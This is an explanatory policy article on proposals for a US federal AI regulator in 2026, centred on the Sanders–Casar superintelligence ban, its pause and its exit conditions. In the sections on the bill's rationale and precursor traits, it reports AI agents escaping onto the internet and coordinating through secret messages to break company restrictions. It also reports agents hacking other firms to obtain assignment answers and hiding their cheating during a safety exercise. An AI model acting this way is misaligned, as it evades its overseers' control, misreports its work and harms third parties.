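# A federal department of artificial intelligence: its mandate, how long it would take to staff, and what delay would mean for a pause

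## What a federal regulator is, and who oversees AI in the United States now

A federal regulator in the United States is a government body with the legal power to make and enforce rules for some part of economic life. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues fraud and unfair competition. No such body exists for artificial intelligence, though several members of Congress proposed creating one in 2026. The proposal that goes furthest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a cabinet department for AI and halt the development of advanced AI systems until that department was operating. Delays in setting up an agency usually just delay its rules. Under a bill like this one they would also prolong the halt, so the details of who creates the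 agency, who runs it and what it may order people to do matter more than usual.

### Departments, commissions and offices

Agencies are "creatures of statute," in the Supreme Court's phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), the statute that creates an agency sets its mandate, meaning its tasks and legal powers, and often much of its internal structure. Congress funds the agency through separate appropriations laws. An agency may not exceed its mandate or ignore a duty in it, and courts have ordered agencies to do things Congress required that they had not done.

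The biggest units are the departments, such as Defense, Commerce or Labor. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2018) counted 15 departments and 85 independent agencies. A secretary leads each department, except Justice, which is led by the attorney general. The president chooses these leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at any time for any reason.

Creating a Department of AI would take an act of Congress, as would transferring a task that Congress gave to a bureau in one department to another department. Presidents could once send Congress a reorganization plan that took effect unless one or both chambers voted it down, but the statute that allowed this has expired. Richard Nixon used such a plan to create the Environmental Protection Agency.

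An independent commission has several members with fixed terms, and Congress often limits how many of them may come from one party. *Administrative Law Primer* (Cole and Shedd, 2014) lists six features that such bodies tend to share, including their own lawyers in court and a budget request that goes straight to Congress. The most important feature was job security. A president could fire a commissioner only for a cause such as neglect of duty, not for decisions he disliked.

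That protection is now mostly gone. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies went to court over similar dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On June 29, 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power. The Court left the Federal Reserve's position undecided.

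An AI commission with the power to write rules and penalize developers would be doing the same sort of work as the FTC, so a president could presumably dismiss its members too. Independent agencies have also lost their exemption from the White House review that other agencies' important rules go through. The exemption rested on a presidential order, and Trump withdrew it in February 2025. A commission would therefore no longer be much more independent than a department, though a department still wouldn't be independent. The main remaining difference is that several people have to agree on a commission's decisions. This brings in more views but, as some commentators cited by Cole and Shedd have argued, can make decisions slower than under a single head. For anyone designing an AI regulator in a hurry, this slightly favors a single head.

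The modest option is an office inside an existing department. Congress can create one by law, or a secretary can set one up under a general statute that lets department heads organize their departments' work. The secretary of Health, Education and Welfare created an Office of Human Development Services this way in 1977. A secretary of labor set up a board to decide whistleblower appeals on the secretary's behalf, and a federal appeals court upheld the board although no statute mentioned it.

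An office of this kind can open quickly, but it can use only the powers that the secretary already holds and chooses to delegate. It is also easy to move. Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one of its branches to another in 2003 and back in 2005. A body that Congress has established is harder to dismantle. In 1973 a federal court stopped the Nixon administration from shutting down the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, while the statute authorizing it was still in force. The federal body that now tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sits inside the Commerce Department, and the standards it develops are voluntary.

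### Guidance and binding rules

Once an agency is founded, it still has to tell companies in writing what to do, and the legal status of what it writes makes a large difference.

A binding rule is a regulation with the force of law. An agency can issue one only if Congress has granted it the power, as Cole and Shedd explain. It must also follow the procedure Congress prescribes, which ordinarily means publishing a proposal and answering the public's comments before the rule becomes final. The agency can then act against a company solely for breaking the rule. The FTC has collected billions of dollars in civil penalties by enforcing its rules.

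Guidance is an agency's advice on how it reads the law or what it would like companies to do. The agency can often publish it without asking the public first. Ignoring it is not an offense in itself, so to punish a company, the agency would have to show that the company had also broken a statute or a binding rule.

Suppose a new AI department publishes a document calling on developers to let outsiders test a model for dangerous hacking abilities before they train a larger one. Developers can choose not to follow the document if it is only guidance. If it is a binding rule, the department can seek a fine or a court order against a developer that skips the test, provided that Congress gave it the power to do so.

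This matters for the Sanders–Casar bill because press reports describe its pause as lasting until the new department has issued "guidelines." A pause's exit condition is the event that the statute names as ending it. Taken literally, "guidelines" could mean a short advisory paper, which the department could issue perhaps within weeks of opening. Nonbinding advice would then replace a pause that bound companies by statute. If the exit condition is instead a set of binding rules, the pause would last as long as it takes to write them, which is much longer.

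The bill does have a second safeguard. After the pause, a company would need a charter, which is the department's permission to build or sell advanced AI. A charter's terms could bind the company that holds it even where no general rule existed. Still, much depends on a word that reporters may have chosen loosely.

### What an agency needs besides a statute

An agency can gain the power to write binding rules on the day the president signs the bill, but building the ability to write good ones takes longer. Regulatory capacity is what an agency needs to carry out its mandate: staff, expertise, money, information and legal power.

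An agency can have some of these and lack the rest. Expertise is a separate item from staff because an agency can hire capable lawyers and still have nobody who can tell whether a developer's safety test measured anything. Even after the agency exists, its money depends on Congress, because federal law bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. One exception is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings. Information is especially hard to get in AI because developers hold most of it, including how much computing power went into a model, what the internal tests found, and what the company plans to train next. A regulator without the legal power to demand these facts has to ask for them.

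The FTC is a mild example of an agency that has legal powers but lacks some of the people meant to use them. It administers about 80 statutes, and the law provides for five commissioners. Trump fired the two Democrats and left their seats empty, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The commission kept its powers, but fewer people remained to decide how to use them. It can still operate with its remaining commissioners and large staff, whereas a new department would start with its full mandate and no employees.

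### Who oversees AI in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI. The Biden administration asked for one after issuing a 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of that either, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

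The federal government instead has a voluntary testing arrangement for AI companies, which Trump established by executive order on June 2, 2026. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American success in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to decide how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to a first group of trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that, under one clause, nothing in the section on this arrangement authorizes "mandatory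 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

So the government gets information when a developer agrees to provide it, and the order gives officials no new power to stop a release. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this arrangement works, because the White House finalized the framework in August and had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

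In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers of Congress, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. One of the few with sponsors from both parties is a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

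None of the bills that would regulate AI development has become law. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until the House passed AI safeguards. Two weeks later, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs. Committees have also been fighting over which of them should lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account of *New York Times* reporting.

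This standstill persists even though the industry's best-known leaders want more oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for it by September. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and wrote that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

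Wanting regulation is not the same as wanting a new department and a pause, though. Amodei has written that he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global," including China, which he thinks is unlikely. Otherwise, he wants democracies to pace the most advanced work through "strong regulation." Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) presented his view alongside that of Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, who objects that technology executives write the laws meant to restrain them. The two positions are compatible, because Amodei can be sincere about the danger even if his company ends up with rules that suit it.

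After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Some of them want drastic steps. Sanders has called AI a national emergency, and Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also called for a pause. Others are more cautious. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who is helping to launch a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice." Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the election to end the patchwork of AI law.

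Two obstacles are procedural. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes, and supporters would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A law founding an AI regulator in 2027 therefore looks possible but well short of likely.

If one does pass, the new body will start with no staff, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. Could it write binding rules soon enough to matter, and what would happen to a pause that had to wait for it?

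## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and its pause

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and any system that shows certain early signs of it. It would only pause the building of other advanced AI systems, which companies could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was in place and had written its rules.

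Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March, to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. Banning superintelligence is a bigger demand, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to make it.

### The permanent ban

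On September 3 the sponsors published a short summary but no legal text. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

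The bill introduced three weeks later raises the threshold in the first half of the definition. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed." The second half now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

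Dropping "match" narrows this half of the ban. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the first wording, any AGI would have been superintelligence by definition, so the bill might have banned a product already on sale. Under the later wording, this half of the ban applies only once a system surpasses people in most domains.

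The definition is less clear about which people a system must outperform. Current models outdo the average adult at many written tasks but still trail specialists at some, so using the average adult as the standard would set a much lower threshold than using leading experts. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a critical blog post, Ganglani (2026) argues that no model on the market comes close to meeting the definition, partly because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do. Those failures don't settle the question, because a system could fail many such tasks and still beat humans in most domains.

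Ganglani also suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably meet the second half of the definition. This seems doubtful, because the definition requires the system itself to plan and execute humanity's downfall, and a design tool needs a person to use it. Such a tool fits better under the part of the ban that covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics."

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen that quotes the introduced text. The six traits in the bill include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*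 (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six traits, and would count use solely within a company as deployment.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies are building today. He notes that when the sponsors announced the bill, they said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. Schlangen writes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts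 as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

A court could avoid his conclusion by reading "automate the process" to mean the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model. Today's systems do parts of that under human direction. But this reading gets harder to defend as humans do less of the work, and it doesn't address the other traits, such as deceiving humans. In July, OpenAI's agents did something that looks a lot like that when they tried to hide their cheating during a safety exercise.

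If Schlangen is right, the end of the pause would matter less to the leading companies than it seems to. The precursor ban doesn't expire with the pause, so a company whose best model had a listed trait would have to remove it before resuming work on the model. The sponsors foresee something like this, since their summary has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company could conceivably remove a habit of resisting shutdown, but it is hard to imagine removing the ability to speed up AI research, which is mostly the ability to program well and design good experiments, and a model without it would be much less useful.

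### What the pause covers

The pause applies to advanced AI systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, one chip would need about 317 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need less than 12 days at full speed, but chips run well below full speed in practice, so a few weeks is more realistic. Training a system of this size therefore takes a company with a large data center.

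That makes the threshold fairly easy to apply for anyone who can see the company's records. But it measures the number of operations used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities, which are the source of the danger. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build equally capable models with fewer operations. The pause would not cover models below the threshold unless they had a precursor trait, so this gap would grow the longer the pause lasted.

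Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The sponsors describe a pause on development, and their summary includes nothing about withdrawing models that people already use. Existing chatbots could presumably stay online unless the precursor ban covered them.

According to Stan, the pause would start immediately. The department meant to oversee advanced AI would not exist yet, so someone else would have to detect any company that secretly kept training. Federal prosecutors could bring criminal cases from the first day, but they don't have engineers watching data centers. The sponsors' summary names no interim enforcer. In its first months, the pause would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers and companies' fear of the penalties.

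Under the Act, a person who broke the ban or the pause, or tried to get around either, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty," which Ganglani identifies as judicial dissolution, a court order to close the business. He contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, where the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Dissolution is a stronger deterrent for a rich company, which can pay a fine and stay in business.

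The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason notes. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A research director might be guilty if she knows that a training run may well produce a model with a listed trait and starts it anyway, hoping that it won't. With 20 years in prison at stake, cautious people will stay well clear of anything the vague definitions might cover, and until the department opens, no specialist regulator can tell them what is covered.

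### What the department would do

The department would be cabinet-level, so it would presumably have a secretary. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. The sponsors describe the board's role only as advice, which suggests the secretary could overrule it.

After the pause ends, a company that wants to train a new model above the threshold would first need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would also require the company to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage in between. If it found a superintelligence, it would supervise the system's destruction.

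This design is demanding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works roughly the same way, because a drug company needs its permission both to begin human trials and to sell the drug, but the FDA has thousands of employees and decades of practice. The AI department would need people who could read a training plan and predict whether the resulting model would have a forbidden trait, which AI companies often can't predict themselves.

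The charter requirement also means that work might not resume when the pause legally ends. If the department had not yet granted any charters by then, no company could lawfully start training. Even with good rules, a department with too few reviewers could keep the industry waiting well after the pause ended.

Under the bill, the department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors' summary lists export controls among the tools for preventing its development abroad.

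### When the pause would end

For a pause that depends on a new agency, the most important part of the bill is the condition for ending the pause. Published descriptions of that condition differ.

| Account | State of the department | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, September 3 | "up and running" | "clear rules and model review processes" established |
| Roll Call, September 23 | established | safety rules promulgated |
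| ABC News, September 23 | created | "guidelines" implemented, or "new federal safety rules" established |
| Stan, September 25 | fully staffed | clear rules set |

ABC News uses "guidelines" in one paragraph and "new federal safety rules" in another for the same event, so "guidelines" was probably a reporter's imprecise wording, and a short advisory paper probably would not be enough to end the pause. Roll Call uses the most precise term, "promulgation." Lawyers use it for formally issuing a rule, which points to binding rules and the procedure that goes with them.

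The descriptions of the department itself vary more. An agency with an acting head, a few dozen employees on loan and a rented floor could claim to be "up and running." "Fully staffed" is far stricter and may never be literally true, since large agencies always have vacancies. Someone would have to decide how many employees make a full staff and then certify that the department had them. If that person were the secretary, whom the president can fire, the president could influence when the pause ends. If the bill named nobody, an AI company or a safety group could go to court over whether the department was fully staffed.

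The phrase about "model review processes" adds another condition for ending the pause. A department can issue a rule requiring companies to submit models for review before it has hired anyone to review them. Under the September 3 wording, the pause would continue until a review process also existed, which makes sense if the goal is never to allow advanced AI development without oversight.

A court would apply the clause in the bill itself, and these descriptions of it can't all be exact. The wording "fully staffed" is especially uncertain, because Stan draws on both the bill's text and the sponsors' section-by-section summary and doesn't attribute the phrase to either. The phrase may explain the exit condition rather than be part of it.

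The published accounts also leave out most of what would determine how soon the condition could be met. Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor Roll Call's account of the introduced bill includes a deadline for the rules, a number of employees, special hiring powers, funding for the department, or a plan for who would run it until the Senate confirmed a secretary. The bill itself may still contain these details. If it doesn't, the department would have to hire and write rules under the ordinary procedures, and the pause would last until it had finished.

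### The case for the bill and the reaction to it

The sponsors base their case mainly on recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Axios adds that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems.

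Casar, who sponsored the bill with Sanders, said cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Meta and OpenAI pledged last year to halt development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors believe that the time to halt has come and that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honor its pledge.

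The two weeks are the most telling detail because they show that a leading company could lose track of its own systems. That is a good reason to have outsiders monitor them. It supports a pause less directly, since a company could in principle fix its monitoring and carry on. The sponsors answer that the companies have had years to do this voluntarily, and Sanders compares the situation to racing toward a cliff, where easing up on the gas is not enough.

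ABC News reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and he objects to "playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. They speak only for themselves, but they know the technology well and are backing a bill that could shut down their employers.

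Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach." Earlier in September he had urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to agree on an enforceable and verifiable deal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that the country certainly needs an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023, and may need a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years. He opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban, so he might support a version of the bill with only the department and the pause.

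Some in the tech industry also object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Amodei's condition that a pause be "truly global" is one form of this objection. Trump expressed the opposite goal at the United Nations that week, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Casar replied to the industry that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry." That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the possibility that Chinese developers might catch up during an American pause. His better answer is the bill's order to seek agreements abroad, for which he cites the Cold War as the precedent in remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Still, the pause would begin immediately and the agreements might take years, so at first it would bind only the United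 States.

Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives in Congress see the ban as a top priority and want the party's potential presidential candidates to take it up. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. After the midterms, in an interview released on November 11, Casar also proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. He thinks it might even attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

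## Other designs for a new AI regulator

Few people have the skills to vet training plans for the Sanders–Casar department, and most of them probably already work for AI companies. Other designs would give a new regulator less to do. How many employees a regulator needs and what they have to know depend largely on its mandate, so a regulator with a more modest one could be ready sooner.

### Ten years of earlier proposals

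In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission that would mostly have advised other agencies. He worried that each agency was dealing with robots separately and that none had enough people who understood them. For example, when drivers reported around 2010 that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the Transportation Department had to bring in NASA engineers to examine the electronics. A purely advisory body can be small, perhaps a few dozen engineers and lawyers.

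A few years later Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed "an FDA for algorithms." His agency would have sorted algorithms by risk, and the riskiest would have needed approval before going on sale, as new drugs do. Approving products takes far more employees than giving advice, because someone has to examine each product while its maker waits.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate panel that he favored an agency able to grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing system run by an independent body, but neither proposal led to a law.

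The most detailed of the early plans is S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group of four colleagues, and it lapsed when the congressional term ended about two weeks later. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience.

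The bill is unusually specific about staff. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules and set their pay freely. The office would also have needed experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

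A small staff might have coped because the job was narrow. The office would have reviewed only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, and only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill barred it from requiring its evaluation to test for anything else, such as whether a model deceives its operators. The office would also have reviewed models only when a developer was about to let outsiders use them, so a company could have kept a dangerous model for its own staff without the office's permission. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, counts internal use as deployment.

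The schedule was still tight. Counting from enactment, the secretary of commerce had 180 days to set up the office, and the under secretary had one year to issue regulations, design the evaluation and set standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). The one-year deadline also applied to rules on how chip sellers and cloud companies must check their foreign customers. If Commerce had used its full 180 days, only about six months would have remained for this work.

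The bill required each review to end within 90 days once the system was running, and it let the under secretary forbid a release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary. The bill contained no pause, so if the office had opened late, companies would probably have kept releasing models without review.

### A department for the government's own AI

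Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9323 in June 2026. It would create a full department with a Senate-confirmed secretary, similar in structure to the Sanders–Casar department but with very different work. PRIA's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill tracker's summary, describes a body that would coordinate AI policy across the government and set standards for federal agencies, which would report AI-related cybersecurity incidents to it. The department would also fund research on federal uses of AI, promote AI literacy in schools and plan for workers whose jobs AI displaces.

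PRIA mentions consumer protections against deepfakes and misinformation, but no licenses, inspections or fines for AI developers. The department would therefore need policy analysts, grant managers, cybersecurity staff and specialists in education and labor. The government already employs many such people, and they are much easier to find than people who can test a frontier model for deception. This department could probably start work sooner than the Sanders–Casar one, but it would do little to control what AI companies build.

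The department would also have a broad mandate, because the bill uses a 2019 defense law's definition of AI, which includes even a spam filter that learns from data. The bill sets no dollar amounts for the department's research and infrastructure work.

One provision addresses the worry that a new department would repeat others' work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have 180 days after enactment to list existing federal AI rules, identify duplication and recommend changes to staffing and statutes. The audit would be useful, but Congress would get the results only after creating the department, so it would make more sense to order the audit now.

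H.R. 9323 does not include a pause. FastDemocracy's *HR 9323* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, on the day Rivas introduced it.

### Rules and emergency orders

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, would go further. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) calls for a commission with a chair and four other members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write binding rules and impose fines, and the companies could challenge its decisions in court. Sunstein describes the proposal as "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative," and leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies.

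That open question matters more for staffing than anything else in his plan. A commission that reads reports and investigates suspicious cases can limit its caseload to what its staff can handle, but a licensing body must answer every application, and a company may not go ahead until it gets an answer.

Sunstein also suggests a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of the commission's creation, possibly with classified and public versions. If the 90 days begin when the president signs the law, the report will be due before the commission has hired many people, and perhaps before it has any confirmed members. The obvious solution would be to borrow employees, as in S. 5616. The report could still be worth having, because it would help the commission decide which rules to write first.

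Sunstein's most useful idea for a regulator that must act quickly is the power to issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats." Agencies can already skip public comment when they have good cause, but he would rather have Congress grant the power explicitly, probably with review by the courts. If a company's agents escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in July, the commission could order that company to stop running them the same week, while other companies continued their work.

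This is a much smaller intervention than a pause on the whole industry, but it works only if the commission learns of an emergency in time, and OpenAI was slow to discover its own breach. A commission with emergency powers but no technical staff would mostly learn about emergencies from the companies or the press. If the regulator were slow to start, companies would stay idle under the Sanders–Casar bill, whereas under Sunstein's plan they would keep building while the commission had no staff qualified to stop them.

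### Why a commission is now harder to justify

Sunstein prefers a commission partly because five members would deliberate more than a single head and bring in more views. He also sees a good argument for making it independent, to reduce political pressure. That argument is much weaker now that the Supreme Court has ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. Sunstein writes that the Court has thrown independent agencies into the "constitutional garbage heap," apart from the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI commission independent.

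The ruling weakens the first reason too. Staggered terms leave a new president with some of a predecessor's appointees, and party limits keep seats for the minority party. Both arrangements work only if the members stay. A president who dislikes the minority members' views can now dismiss those members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC. The commission then offers little more deliberation than a department whose secretary consults widely.

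This design still has the practical disadvantages of a commission. The Senate would have to confirm several people to fill it instead of one, and it would need a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members, so it could not decide cases. If a pause depended on rules from an AI commission, a president could prolong the pause by firing two or three people.

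Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise, and the next president would not have made it. It might restrain a president who cares about appearing consistent, but such a president would be less likely to fire commissioners over policy anyway.

An independent regulator would still be preferable if Congress could create one, because an AI regulator's orders could cost a handful of very rich companies billions of dollars, and those companies have strong reason to lobby the White House. But Congress probably can't create one, so a department seems better if the regulator has to start quickly.

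### Licensing and the nuclear precedent

Representative Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, has called for an AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He also became a cosponsor of H.R. 9323 on September 24, the day after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The nuclear commission licenses reactors and keeps its own inspectors at every working plant, but according to PRIA, Rivas's department would have no comparable power over AI companies.

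Under the nuclear model, engineers would review each large AI training run in advance, and inspectors would work inside the laboratories. This design is the closest of these to the Sanders–Casar charter and would need about as many scarce experts. The inspectors might be the most valuable part, because they would learn about an escaped agent sooner than an office in Washington would, and Congress could require them before any licensing system existed.

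Critics object that this model stifled nuclear power. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, although a reactor produces almost no carbon dioxide while it runs. People blame the commission partly because a licensing agency has a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to avoid delays. The public would blame it for approving a reactor that melts down, but would hardly notice if it delayed a safe one for five years, even though a coal plant may run in its place.

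The commission was only part of the cause, however. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, interest rates rose, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned much of the public against nuclear power. Utilities had begun canceling orders before the accident. At the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, construction took much longer than licensing, though some of that time went to following the commission's rules on site. The owners applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the first reactor did not enter commercial service until 2023.

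Even four years would be far too long for an AI review. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a long review is short compared with its working life, but companies replace their best AI models within months. In 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and an AI license that took that long would often arrive after the model was obsolete. A regulator that licensed AI models the way the commission licenses reactors would need to decide in weeks, which would require more reviewers or a less thorough review.

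In 2024 Congress tried to correct the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's caution by telling it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Sunstein's plan includes a similar safeguard from the start, since his AI commission would generally have to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. Cost-benefit analysis works well for rules such as reporting requirements, where economists can estimate both sides, but badly for a small and unknown chance of catastrophe, where the result depends almost entirely on the assumed probability.

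People who want a pause may not mind the nuclear comparison. If they are right that advanced AI could kill everyone, approving too few models is a much less serious mistake than approving too many. The objection is strongest for ordinary AI products, which is a reason to keep the licensing threshold high.

### A committee of Congress and an immediate pause

Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a congressional committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. It would be modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress established in 1946. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 7 that she also wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China.

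Slotkin (2026) calls the committee the "first step" and wants it to have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. A committee cannot itself pass a law, but the atomic energy committee was powerful because it could send bills to the floor of both chambers, which joint committees usually cannot do. A similar joint committee for AI could end the fights over which committee should lead if the existing committees agreed to give up some of their jurisdiction.

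A joint committee also has a legal advantage over any new agency, because the House and Senate can create it by concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign and can't veto. The committee could start with a few dozen staff and demand documents and testimony from AI companies. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress backs a similar body because of the danger from automated AI research.

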